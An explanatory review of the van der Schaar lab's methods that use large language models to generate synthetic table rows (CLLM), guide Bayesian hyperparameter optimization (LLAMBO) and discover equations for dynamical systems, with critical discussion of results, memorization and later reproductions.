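# Mihaela van der Schaar's lab: large language models for optimization, data augmentation and scientific modeling

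## What a language model can add when data are scarce

Most machine learning methods start from data alone, and they do poorly when there is little of it. Records of 20 patients are too few to train a reliable predictor of who will die of Covid-19. Testing five configurations of a learning algorithm gives little information about which configuration is best. Many different equations for how the body clears the anticoagulant warfarin could fit blood samples from 33 people taking it. A human expert with the same data would do better, because a doctor already knows that older patients die more often, and a pharmacologist knows roughly how the liver breaks down a drug. A method's prior knowledge is what it brings to a problem before using that problem's data.

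A large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer a written prompt, holds a good deal of such knowledge, which users can draw out by asking questions. In 2023 and 2024 the group of Mihaela van der Schaar, professor of machine learning, artificial intelligence and medicine at the University of Cambridge, published four methods that try to use it. *Curated LLM* (Seedat, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), introduced CLLM, which generates extra rows for small tables. *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, introduced LLAMBO, which chooses the settings to try next when tuning a learning algorithm. The other two methods, both presented at the NeurIPS conference,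 write equations for systems that change over time. *Data-Driven Discovery of Dynamical Systems in Pharmacology using Large Language Models* (Holt, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced D3, which finds equations for a drug's passage through the body. *Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems* (Holt, Liu and van der Schaar, 2024) introduced HDTwinGen, which automates the design of simulators that add a neural network to such equations.

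### The same table with and without its names

An LLM can often learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

If an LLM's prompt contains 20 patient rows such as 82, 1, 1, 0, 1 (an invented example) and no column headings, the model can generate the next row only from regularities among the numbers. If the columns are labeled age, fever, kidney disease, asthma and died, it can also use what it learned in training about age, kidneys and infection.

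Seedat and colleagues ran this comparison on records of Covid-19 patients in Brazil. They gave GPT-4 20 real rows and asked for new ones. In one prompt, they described the dataset, named and explained the columns, and told the model to use its "medical knowledge about covid and Brazil". The other prompt contained only the numbers. They scored the output for precision (roughly, the share of generated rows that look like real ones) and recall (the share of the real variety that the generated rows cover). Without the text, precision fell from 0.41 to 0.13, while recall fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. A classifier trained on the generated rows scored 0.66 instead of 0.74. On Compas, a public table from US criminal justice, precision fell from 0.69 to 0.27 and recall did not fall.

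So the names mostly kept the rows plausible. The paper stresses a slightly different benefit, that context lets GPT-4 generate kinds of patients missing from the prompt. Extra patient rows did not reliably make up for the missing text. With 100 Covid patients, the two prompts gave almost equally useful data (0.75 and 0.74), but with 200 the gap was wide again (0.75 and 0.60).

The reverse experiment kept the text in the prompt but only one example. Classifiers trained on the resulting rows scored 70.2, compared with 73.9 with 20 examples in the prompt and 74.7 with 100. The paper labels these figures accuracy, but the last two match values it reports elsewhere as AUC, a classifier score where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect ranking. If the first is also an AUC, GPT-4's general knowledge and a single patient produced slightly better classifiers than training directly on the 20 real patients,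 which gave 68.5. With one example, GPT-4 defaulted to typical patients in their seventies and left out a group of people over 87 with several serious illnesses, who made up less than 3.5% of the records. These patients appeared in the output when the prompt contained more real examples.

### Knowledge or memorization

The usual way to adapt a model to new data is fine-tuning, which continues the training and changes the model's weights. A model with a very large number of weights can fit 20 rows closely without learning anything general. Seedat and colleagues compared CLLM with GReaT, a method that fine-tunes an LLM to write table rows. With data from 20 Covid patients, classifiers trained on GReaT's rows reached an AUC of 57.4, and those trained on GPT-4's rows reached 73.8. With 200 patients, and after the researchers filtered poor rows out of both sets, the scores were 73.1 for GReaT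 and 74.6 for GPT-4. GReaT uses a different and far smaller LLM than GPT-4, so the comparison is not clean, but the narrowing gap is consistent with overfitting on the smaller sample.

Memorization is harder to rule out. An LLM may repeat a dataset, equation or answer from its training data instead of inferring it, and a score on a public dataset does not distinguish the two. Adult, a table of incomes that machine learning papers have used for decades, is freely available online. If GPT-4 generates good synthetic rows for Adult, it may have learned how schooling relates to income, or it may be reproducing a table it saw in training. OpenAI has not published the training text, so outsiders cannot check. The difference matters because only general knowledge would help a hospital with data on just 20 patients. GPT-4's unfiltered rows for Adult gave an AUC of about 50, no better than chance.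 This is mild evidence against recitation, since Adult should have been among the easiest tables to recite.

The lab relied mainly on private data to guard against the LLM reproducing memorized rows. Four of CLLM's seven datasets are medical ones that require authorization, and Liu and colleagues added three proprietary and two synthetic datasets to their public benchmark. Good results on these datasets make memorization unlikely, but the LLM could still have used published findings about the same patients. One of the four medical datasets, MAGGIC, holds records of heart-failure patients, and a risk score based on those patients appeared in the *European Heart Journal* in 2013. GPT-4 could have learned which factors predict death in this population without being trained on the records themselves. That knowledge is useful to a doctor, but it makes MAGGIC an easier test than a disease with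 no published risk score.

Removing the names of variables tests whether their meaning contributes anything. Liu and colleagues tried this with hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. When they replaced the names with "X_i" and dropped the description of the problem, the LLM's predictions and uncertainty estimates both got worse.

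Holt and colleagues removed the text in two steps, which is more informative. On simulated lung tumors under chemotherapy and radiotherapy, HDTwinGen's mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and observed values) was 0.13 with the full prompt. Removing the description of the system but keeping variable names such as "tumor_volume" in the code template gave an error of 0.06, which is no real change given the wide spread between runs. Replacing those names with x1, x2 and so on raised the error to 1.5. Most of the useful knowledge seems to have come from a handful of names. On historical counts of hares and lynxes, however, the renaming made no clear difference (291 and 297). These results can't distinguish knowledge from memorization, because a name could also prompt a model to recall a text it had memorized.

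As a harder test, Holt and colleagues wrote five versions of the tumor equation with additions that have no basis in biology, so that these versions could not have been in the LLM's training data. HDTwinGen's error stayed below 0.25 on three of them. On the two that added a sine or cosine wave in time, its error was above 54, barely better than the LLM's first guess with fitted constants (about 56 and 57). The search may have improved so little on that guess because knowledge of tumors gives no reason to look for a wave.

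### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The case for LLAMBO draws on theory as well as experiments. LLAMBO performs Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best input to a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate, using a model of past results to choose each new trial. This model, called the surrogate, must predict a trial's outcome and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. To motivate using an LLM as the surrogate, Liu and colleagues cite *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits that paper with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning and lists several that followed.

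Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible explanation and reweights the explanations by how well they account for the data. Xie and colleagues argue that predicting text forces a model into something similar. Each training document, they assume, has a hidden concept that governs what tends to follow what. In a short biography a name comes first, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, the model has to work out the concept from the words so far. Now suppose a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The prediction averages over every concept that might lie behind the prompt:

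$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The first factor is what a concept predicts, and the second is how probable that concept is given the prompt. After *n* examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one scales as exp(*n* · *r*). Here *r* is the logarithm of the ratio of the prompt's probability under the wrong concept to its probability under the right one, divided by *n*. If *r* settles at a negative number, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. The pattern "name, then nationality" then dominates the prediction, and the model answers "Polish".

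LLAMBO expresses its surrogate as an integral of the same form. The hidden structure that links settings to scores replaces the concept, and the prior over that structure is whatever the LLM learned about tuning during training.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Xie and colleagues assume that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple text generators in which each word depends on an unseen state and each state depends only on the one before. They also assume that the LLM has learned the distribution of these documents exactly and that the prompt's concept is among those in the training text. Prompts also differ from ordinary documents, where "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German", so each example has to provide more information about the concept than this mismatch destroys. In-context learning did emerge when they trained small models on artificial text that fit this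 setup, but real training text is much messier.

Even granting all this, the main theorem concerns the single most likely answer as the number of examples grows without limit, while Bayesian optimization needs sound probabilities after five trials. A model can identify the most likely answer every time and still be badly overconfident, and LLAMBO's experiments suggest that this happens. The order in which past trials are listed carries no information, so a Bayesian reasoner would ignore it. LLAMBO's first version was poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty did not match its actual errors well, and Liu and colleagues identified sensitivity to order as a likely cause. They responded by shuffling the examples between repeated queries. They concede that this has no principled basis in probability, and the standard surrogate, a Gaussian process, still gave better uncertainty estimates.

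*AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using LLMs in place of experts to supply prior distributions, recounts a more direct challenge to the Bayesian reading, which is evidence that LLMs violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property requires that a model's predictions not drift, on average, as it extends the data with its own guesses. Any Bayesian learner must satisfy it when the order of the data doesn't matter. *AutoElicit* treats whether an LLM behaves like a Bayesian learner as a question to test on each task, which seems sensible. The Bayesian reading is a fair reason to try an LLM on a problem with few data, but it doesn't justify trusting the LLM's probabilities.

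### Proposals and checks

The other three methods depend less on the LLM, because it only has to make useful proposals, which a numerical procedure then evaluates. CLLM trains a classifier on the real rows and drops generated rows when the classifier is confident that their labels are wrong. In D3 and HDTwinGen, the LLM writes an equation as computer code, an optimizer fits the constants to the data, and the error on held-out data determines which equations are kept for the next round. LLAMBO also tests every setting it chooses in an actual trial, but the LLM's own predictions determine which settings are tried.

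Under this arrangement, a bad proposal does little harm if the check catches it. But how much the check catches depends on the data, which are scarce by assumption. CLLM's classifier learns from the same 20 patients that appear in the prompt, so if none of them is under 40, it has little basis for assessing a generated 35-year-old. An equation with a few constants is tested more strictly when it has to predict data from patients left out of the fitting, but Holt, Qian and colleagues had only 33 warfarin patients, so they could leave out few.

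The lab places part of this work in a larger program it calls "reality-centric AI". The van der Schaar Lab's *AI Agents*, an essay on its website, defines this as AI that can cope with the messiness of the real world instead of benchmarks and toy problems. The lab sees agents, systems that perceive, reason and act toward a goal, as the clearest form of it. The essay counts HDTwinGen and D3 among the first academic demonstrations of such agents and does not list LLAMBO or CLLM. It is a generous retrospective by the lab on its own research. It credits D3 with making discoveries "without heavy human intervention", but D3's user has to supply a description of the system and its variables, and the HDTwinGen paper lists its dependence on human experts as a limitation. The lab's more recent work keeps the pattern of proposing and checking. The van der Schaar Lab's *ICML 2026* (2026), a preview of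 that year's conference papers, describes a "propose-and-prune" search for equations and a system that verifies clinical scoring rules suggested by an LLM.

The experiments behind the four methods mainly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long superseded. The newer models can probably supplement a small table of data with more knowledge. But their training data may also include these papers, one of which prints the altered tumor equations in full, so anyone repeating the memorization tests now would need new equations and data that are still private.

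## LLAMBO: choosing which settings to try next

In the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) has six hyperparameters. Ten values for each would give a million combinations, and the only sure way to judge a combination is to train the forest with it and measure the error. This takes seconds for a small forest but can take days for a large neural network, so someone tuning a large network may have time for only 25 trials, or as few as five.

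Bayesian optimization is a method for finding good settings in few trials. It begins with a few trials, often at random settings, and fits a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate takes little compute to run, so it can predict results for many untested combinations. A formula called the acquisition function converts each prediction into a score for how useful it would be to try that combination. The program runs the trial with the highest score, adds the result to its data, updates the surrogate and repeats.

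The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Its uncertainty is small near earlier trials and grows with distance from them. Researchers judge the search by its regret, the gap between the best result so far and the best possible one. Liu and colleagues divide this gap by the range from the best result to the worst, so 0 is the best score and 1 is the worst.

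### Why the uncertainty matters

LLAMBO's acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best error so far, counting any worse outcome as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(s_{\text{best}}-s,\,0)\right]=(s_{\text{best}}-\mu)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{s_{\text{best}}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *s* is the candidate's unknown error, which the surrogate predicts to be normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

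Suppose the best error so far is 0.10. One candidate has a predicted error of 0.09 ± 0.02, and another has 0.11 ± 0.05. The second has the larger expected improvement, about 0.015 against 0.014, because its wider uncertainty gives it a fair chance of being much better than 0.10. If the surrogate is overconfident and gives the second candidate an uncertainty of only 0.02, its expected improvement drops to about 0.004, and the search picks the first candidate instead. If this happens repeatedly, the search will keep testing small variations on what already works, so calibration matters as much here as accuracy.

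### What the language model does

LLAMBO gives an LLM three jobs in this loop, and a user can adopt any of them separately.

The LLM can suggest the first trials before there are any results, which is called warm-starting. The prompt names the learning algorithm and the allowed range of each hyperparameter. Fuller versions add the size of the dataset, the types of its columns and how strongly they correlate.

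Once there are results, the LLM also proposes candidates. The prompt lists past trials, each with its score, and asks for settings that would reach a target score:

$$s'=s_{\min}-\alpha\,(s_{\max}-s_{\min})$$

Here *s*<sub>min</sub> and *s*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest errors so far, and α controls how ambitious the target is. If past errors run from 0.10 to 0.30, α = 0.01 gives a target error of 0.098, slightly better than the best so far, while α = −0.2 gives 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that the best single candidate came at α = 0.01, but that the average candidate got worse once α rose above zero. For full searches they settled on −0.1, which gives a target of 0.12 in this example. LLAMBO therefore requests settings slightly worse than the best it has, and relies on variety among 20 candidates to find a better one.

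The LLM then acts as the surrogate. It reads the past trials as lines of text, followed by one candidate, and predicts that candidate's score. LLAMBO queries the LLM ten times, shuffling the past trials, and uses the mean of the answers as its prediction and their standard deviation as its uncertainty. The standard deviation measures how much the answers vary, which need not match how wrong they are, so LLAMBO would report zero uncertainty if the LLM gave the same wrong answer ten times.

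### The original results

Liu and colleagues tested LLAMBO with GPT-3.5 on 74 tuning tasks, each pairing a dataset with a learning algorithm. The main end-to-end test covered 50 of them, half on public datasets and half on private or synthetic ones. They ran each 25-trial search with five random seeds. The four baselines were two Gaussian-process optimizers; SMAC, which uses a random forest as its surrogate; and Optuna's version of TPE, which models where good and bad settings lie and samples where good ones are relatively common. All methods started from the same five random points, so LLAMBO got no help from warm-starting.

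LLAMBO had the lowest average regret on both halves, with its clearest lead in the early trials. The result also held on the other 24 tasks, but performance varied by learning algorithm. In a wider comparison of ten optimizers on the public datasets, LLAMBO's average rank was 2.0 for decision trees but 5.1 for neural networks, where four others did better. For support vector machines, another kind of classifier, its average rank on the private and synthetic data was 4.9, compared with 2.3 for one of the Gaussian process optimizers.

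Tests of LLAMBO's separate parts help explain its early lead. Warm starts from the LLM led to lower regret than random starts, even when the prompt gave no information about the dataset. The LLM's predictions were more accurate than those of a Gaussian process or SMAC at every sample size from 5 to 30 trials, though the Gaussian process was better calibrated, especially with few trials. The LLM also proposed better candidates on average than TPE, with the largest gap at five trials. Hiding the hyperparameters' names made both its predictions and its candidates worse. But the tests of predictions and candidates used only five tasks, all involving random forests, which are among the algorithms LLAMBO tunes best.

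The prompt includes instructions for the LLM to avoid round numbers and the ends of the allowed ranges. Without such instructions, the share of candidates that were new and within the allowed ranges fell from 92% to 69%.

LLAMBO takes a lot of computing, because with 20 candidates and ten predictions for each, every trial needs about 220 answers from the LLM. *LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for its own implementation of LLAMBO, with half as many candidates, on a random forest tuning task. For 20 trials, LLAMBO took about an hour and ordinary Bayesian optimization took 49 seconds. Three extra minutes per trial hardly matter if each trial is a day of laboratory work, but if a trial takes seconds, the time would be better spent on more trials.

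### A reproduction with an open model

In November 2025, three students at the University of Ljubljana published *Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025). They replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. As in the original study, warm starts gave lower regret than random ones, the LLM's candidates were better on average than TPE's, and removing the names and descriptions made the predictions worse.

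The two studies disagree about the surrogate. In the reproduction, SMAC predicted scores most accurately and Gaussian processes had the best calibration, while LLAMBO was overconfident and less accurate with few trials. The original study found that LLAMBO predicted best, most clearly when data were scarce. The students changed the LLM and rewrote the baselines, and either change could explain the different result. Their paper has some slips (its abstract credits LLAMBO to the wrong authors, and it counts 30 tasks in the main test instead of 50), and it reports results for LLAMBO's parts but not a full search against the baselines. I would not treat the reproduction as a refutation, but it casts real doubt on the original claim about prediction, which rested on five random forest tasks.

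The smaller models, Gemma 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, failed altogether. They often left out hyperparameters or broke the required format, and their predicted scores did not track the real ones.

### The autoresearch study

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a tougher test. It builds on Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* program, which lets an LLM agent improve a small language model by repeatedly editing its training code. The team extracted 14 hyperparameters from the code, set a range for each, and gave nine methods 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, with three seeds. Each trial trained the small model for five minutes and scored it in bits per byte, a measure of how well it predicts unseen text (lower is better). Settings that made the model too large for the available memory crashed the run.

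The comparison included two versions of LLAMBO. The table shows the one that Ferreira and colleagues wrote to follow the original paper, along with most of the competing methods. Qwen3.5-27B is an open model with 27 billion parameters. CMA-ES is a classical optimizer that samples settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution toward the better ones.

| Method | Best bits per byte (mean ± spread across seeds) | Trials that ran out of memory |
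|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
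| Agent choosing the 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

LLAMBO did no better than random search, given the spread. The other version, a port for the Optuna software, hides failed trials from the surrogate. It scored 0.9882 and ran out of memory even more often. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that small and mid-sized LLMs fail to learn from the trial history which settings cause crashes.

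The way the study scored crashes may also have hurt LLAMBO. It gave each crash a score of 100 bits per byte, about a hundred times worse than any working model. With α = −0.1, a best score of 0.98 and a worst of 100, LLAMBO's formula gives a target of about 10.9, far worse than any successful run would produce. If the reimplementation included crashes in that formula, its prompts requested bad settings from the LLM. The original benchmarks didn't have this problem, so the study partly tested LLAMBO on something it was never designed for, though failed runs are common in real tuning.

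In Centaur, the paper's own hybrid, CMA-ES runs the search. On 30% of trials, an LLM is given the center, width and shape of the cloud CMA-ES samples from, along with the best five settings and the last 20 trials. The LLM can replace the settings CMA-ES proposes, and it nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from every result, including those from the LLM's replacements. In one trial the LLM made two changes that CMA-ES could have found only by trial and error: it rounded a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware, and switched to an attention pattern that needs less memory.

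With Qwen3.5-27B, Centaur's lead over TPE is too small to mean much. The lead with Opus 4.6 is more convincing, although three seeds on a single task is weak evidence. Raising Qwen3.5-27B's share of the proposals to half improved the score slightly, to 0.9746 on two seeds, but raising it to 80% worsened the score to 0.9902, well behind CMA-ES alone.

### Keeping the Gaussian process

Other groups have also kept a statistical surrogate and limited the LLM to suggestions. Chang and colleagues propose three ways to do so in LLINBO. The simplest shifts control from the LLM to a Gaussian process on a schedule. In a 20-trial search, the Gaussian process picks the first trial with a probability of 5%, the fourth with 80%, and every trial from the fifth on. The second rejects a suggestion if its acquisition score falls too far below the best available, with a tolerance that shrinks over time. The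 third draws possible values for the suggested point from the Gaussian process and keeps those that beat the model's best current prediction. It then refits the model as if it had observed them, which pulls the search toward that region. If no value qualifies, it ignores the suggestion.

Chang and colleagues prove that, for all three, total regret grows at the same rate as in standard Bayesian optimization, up to logarithmic factors, even if the LLM's suggestions are useless or adversarial. This guarantee concerns growth over many trials. If a laboratory can run only ten, bad advice could still waste three of them.

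In their experiments, which also used GPT-3.5, LLAMBO's regret often stopped falling early and ordinary Bayesian optimization overtook it. Six of the tasks were mathematical test functions, which the prompt described only in phrases such as "highly multimodal", so the model could make little use of its general knowledge. But LLAMBO did poorly on their tuning tasks too. With the newer GPT-5 mini, a simplified LLAMBO that just asks the model for the next point performed about as well as Bayesian optimization.

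They also tested using the LLM only to suggest the starting points and leaving the rest to a Gaussian process. This beat a random start on all three functions they tried. The scheduled version of LLINBO did better still from the same starting points, so the LLM's later suggestions also helped.

*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) takes a softer approach. The LLM names a promising region of settings, or a single point, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The method then raises the Gaussian process's predictions in and around that region:

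$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x)=\mu(x)+\lambda\sum_{g} a_g\,k(x,x_g)$$

The points *x<sub>g</sub>* cover the region, the weights *a<sub>g</sub>* average over them, and *k* measures how closely the results at two points should move together. The strength λ is set so that a confidence of 0.6 raises the region's predicted average by 0.6 standard deviations. The LLM therefore has little influence where the Gaussian process's uncertainty is already low. The uncertainty stays the same, so the LLM's poor calibration cannot distort it directly.

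This method did better than LLAMBO and ordinary Bayesian optimization on four scientific datasets. In a new laboratory experiment on battery electrolytes, it reached 90% of the best observed value within six rounds, while the others needed more than ten. Randomly chosen regions did not produce the same fast start, so the LLM's choice of region mattered. The version of LLAMBO tested here used a Gaussian process as its surrogate, so the results don't show how well LLMs work as surrogates.

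These two papers and the autoresearch study each promote a rival method, which is a reason to discount LLAMBO's poor results somewhat. Still, their designs fit the Ljubljana students' finding that the LLM's suggestions are useful, particularly at the start, but a conventional model is better at keeping track of the results.

### Research without a list of settings

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended AI research tasks, reports a much more favorable result for LLMs. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out. Each run ends after 40 hours of H100 GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, so it needed less than half the experimental computing to reach the same score. The 95% interval for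 that estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and because 24 experts were spread over the eight tasks, the best human attempt was the best of only about three people's. Claude also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

This does not contradict the autoresearch study, because the tasks are different. Tuning starts with a fixed list of settings and a range for each, and every trial returns one number. The only decision is which point to test next, which is what TPE and CMA-ES were built for. A TasteVal task has no such list. The researcher has to decide what to vary and what to measure, and work out why an experiment failed, so TPE could not be used. The comparisons also differ, since Opus 5.5 was compared with people and LLAMBO with specialized algorithms.

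The autoresearch results are consistent with this. On the fixed list of 14 settings, switching from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to one with 27 billion barely changed the agent's score (from 0.9908 to 0.9904, where lower is better). When the agent could rewrite the training code, the same switch improved the score from 0.9910 to 0.9814, and Opus 4.6 brought it to 0.9770, level with TPE. Opus 5.5, a later model in that series, may well do better.

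## CLLM: generating extra rows for small tables

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with artificial examples. This is easy with photographs, because a mirror image of a cat still shows a cat. Tables have no equivalent, since changing a patient's age from 60 to 80 may also change whether the patient would have survived. Researchers therefore usually fit a generator to the real rows and use it to produce similar artificial rows, called synthetic data.

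A generator fitted to 20 rows can add little to them. SMOTE, a widely used method, picks a real row and one of its nearest neighbors and creates a new row somewhere between the two. If the youngest of the 20 patients is 45, SMOTE can't generate a 30-year-old. Neural generators such as TVAE, which compresses rows and rebuilds them with variations, are less restricted in principle. But when Seedat and colleagues tested TVAE on a sample of 20 Covid patients who were all over 40, its rows stayed close to the sample, while GPT-4 also generated younger patients. TVAE's rows covered about half of the variety among real patients, and GPT-4's covered 87%.

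### The prompt

CLLM's prompt has three parts. The background describes the dataset, the prediction task and the columns. The examples are the real rows, written out as text with their labels. The instructions are to generate 1,000 realistic and varied rows in a fixed format, with labels that fit the other columns, and not to copy the examples.

Because the LLM's weights stay frozen, users need no specialized hardware. This is an advantage for hospitals in poorer countries, which the method is meant to help. Users also pay for the LLM only once, to generate the synthetic rows, and can then train any classifier on them. Having an LLM classify patients directly would cost money for each new patient.

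### The filter

An LLM may give a plausible patient an implausible outcome. CLLM's filter, which the paper calls curation, tries to remove such rows.

CLLM first trains a classifier on the real rows alone. It uses XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model at each of *E* points in this process is a checkpoint. At checkpoint *e*, the classifier assigns a probability *p<sub>e</sub>* to the label that the LLM gave a synthetic row. CLLM averages over the checkpoints to get the row's confidence *c* and its data uncertainty *u*:

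$$c=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e,\qquad u=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(1-p_e)$$

The uncertainty peaks at 0.25, when every checkpoint gives the label a probability of 50%. CLLM discards a row if *c* is below 0.2 and *u* is below three-quarters of the gap between the highest and lowest *u* among the synthetic rows.

Suppose two synthetic patients are both labeled "died" and the classifier has four checkpoints. For the first patient, the classifier gives that label probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so *c* = 0.15 and *u* = 0.12. For the second, it gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so *c* = 0.40 and *u* = 0.235. If *u* ranges from 0.02 to 0.25 across the synthetic rows, the limit on *u* is about 0.17. CLLM discards the first patient and keeps the second, whose label is doubtful but not clearly wrong.

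The second condition may be redundant. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so

$$u=c-\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e^2\;\le\;c-c^2=c(1-c)$$

Any row with *c* below 0.2 therefore has *u* below 0.16. The limit on *u* in the example is 0.17, so only the confidence test affects the outcome. The same is true whenever the gap between the highest and lowest *u* is at least about 0.213.

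With a smaller gap, the second condition can make CLLM keep rows it would otherwise discard. If *u* ran from 0.10 to 0.25, the limit would fall to about 0.11 and CLLM would keep the first patient, even though the classifier gives the label "died" only a 15% chance. Seedat and colleagues do not report the gap for any dataset, so it is unclear whether the second limit ever changed a decision.

The paper's appendix compares the chosen limits with two alternatives, using GPT-3.5 and 20 real rows, and concludes that the original pair strikes a good balance across the datasets. But each alternative changes both limits at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the second. The "aggressive" alternative (0.95 for confidence, 0.2 for uncertainty) also, oddly, discards a row whose label the classifier consistently gives a probability of 80% but keeps one at 50%.

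### Results on seven datasets

Seedat and colleagues drew samples of 20, 40, 100 and 200 rows from each of seven datasets, four of them private, and repeated every test with ten random seeds. They trained four kinds of classifier on the synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. They compared CLLM with six other generators, including SMOTE, TVAE, GReaT and three other neural methods, and ran each of the six with and without CLLM's filter.

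CLLM with GPT-4 had the highest AUC in 20 of the 28 combinations of dataset and sample size. Its lead was clearest with few rows, and with 200 rows it came first on only three datasets. The table gives the scores for the 20-row samples.

| Dataset | Real rows only | GPT-4, unfiltered | GPT-4, filtered | Best rival, with or without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid deaths | 68.50 | 73.78 | 73.87 | 68.56 |
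| CUTRACT (prostate cancer) | 70.12 | 71.15 | 72.50 | 70.42 |
| MAGGIC (heart failure) | 57.13 | 60.70 | 61.48 | 57.38 |
| SEER (prostate cancer) | 80.67 | 84.53 | 84.82 | 80.60 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 63.11 | 68.01 | 67.91 | 64.62 |
| Adult (income) | 77.45 | 50.39 | 71.48 | 77.25 |
| Drug use | 70.84 | 75.08 | 75.29 | 72.65 |

Without the filter, none of the six competing methods beat training on the 20 real rows on any dataset. This test is harsher than normal use, where the training set would also include the real rows. Still, it suggests that conventional augmentation helps little with so few rows.

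Most of CLLM's gain came from GPT-4, and the filter added little. Excluding the Adult dataset, filtering raised the AUC of GPT-4's data by an average of 0.4 points with 20 real rows and 1.4 points with 200. A larger gain with more real rows is expected, because the filter learns from them. Filtering helped weak generators far more, raising GReaT's AUC on SEER from 47.6 to 74.4.

On Adult, augmentation made the classifiers worse. Those trained on the 20 real rows had an AUC of 77.45, while those trained on GPT-4's rows had 50.39, or 71.48 after filtering. More examples in the prompt made the unfiltered data worse, and with 200 the AUC fell to 40.96. An AUC that far below 50 means the classifiers tended to rank people in the wrong order, which suggests that the labels were systematically wrong and not just noisy. Classifiers trained on rows from GPT-3.5 and four open models also scored between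 47 and 58 on Adult with 20 real rows. Because all six LLMs had this problem, the fault probably lies in the prompt or in how the researchers coded the data, but the paper does not identify a cause.

A user with 20 rows doesn't have enough test data to detect such a failure. The paper proposes using the share of discarded rows as a warning, because the synthetic datasets that lost the most rows to the filter also gave the lowest AUCs. This is useful advice, though it assumes that the filter's classifier assesses rows reliably.

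CLLM also depends on the text in its prompt. Without that text, GPT-4's Covid rows were less plausible than even TVAE's. Translating the column names had a milder effect. With 20 Covid patients, the filtered data scored 73.87 with English names, 73.06 with Swahili and 70.01 with Hausa. On a particle physics dataset with column names like "m_bb", CLLM did well with the smallest samples, but with 100 rows TVAE scored 76.05 and CLLM 73.42, both after filtering.

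### Patients unlike any in the sample

The strongest argument for using an LLM is that it can supply kinds of patients that the sample lacks. On the Covid data with 20 real rows, GPT-4's synthetic data raised accuracy by 8.7 points for patients recorded as Amarela (of East Asian descent). Each sample contained at most one such patient. The gain was 6.4 points for patients aged 40 or under and 4.5 for those with kidney disease, while TVAE's data lowered accuracy for all three groups. These figures somewhat overstate GPT-4's benefit, because Seedat and colleagues chose the five groups with the largest gains. One of the five, Parda (mixed race), was hardly underrepresented, since it made up as many as 11 of the 20 patients.

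The filter could undo this benefit. Suppose that in a sample of 20 patients, everyone under 60 survived and none of them had a weakened immune system. A decision tree that splits at age 60 predicts survival for everyone younger. If GPT-4 then generates a 35-year-old with a weakened immune system who died, the classifier will probably give that label a low probability at every checkpoint, and CLLM will discard a realistic row.

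The uncertainty score does not protect against this. It measures how close the predictions are to 50%, not how far a row lies from the training data. Seedat and colleagues draw this distinction and chose the first kind of uncertainty because they wanted to catch wrong labels. Setting the confidence limit low does help, since the filter then removes only rows whose labels the classifier rates very unlikely.

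Their main evidence that the filter removes the right rows comes from a second classifier, which they trained on a much larger set of held-out real data. For every generator, the classifier's predictions matched the labels of kept rows more often than those of discarded rows. They also compared each row GPT-4 generated with its ten nearest neighbors among the synthetic rows. On average, 74% of a kept row's neighbors shared its label, compared with 58% for a discarded row.

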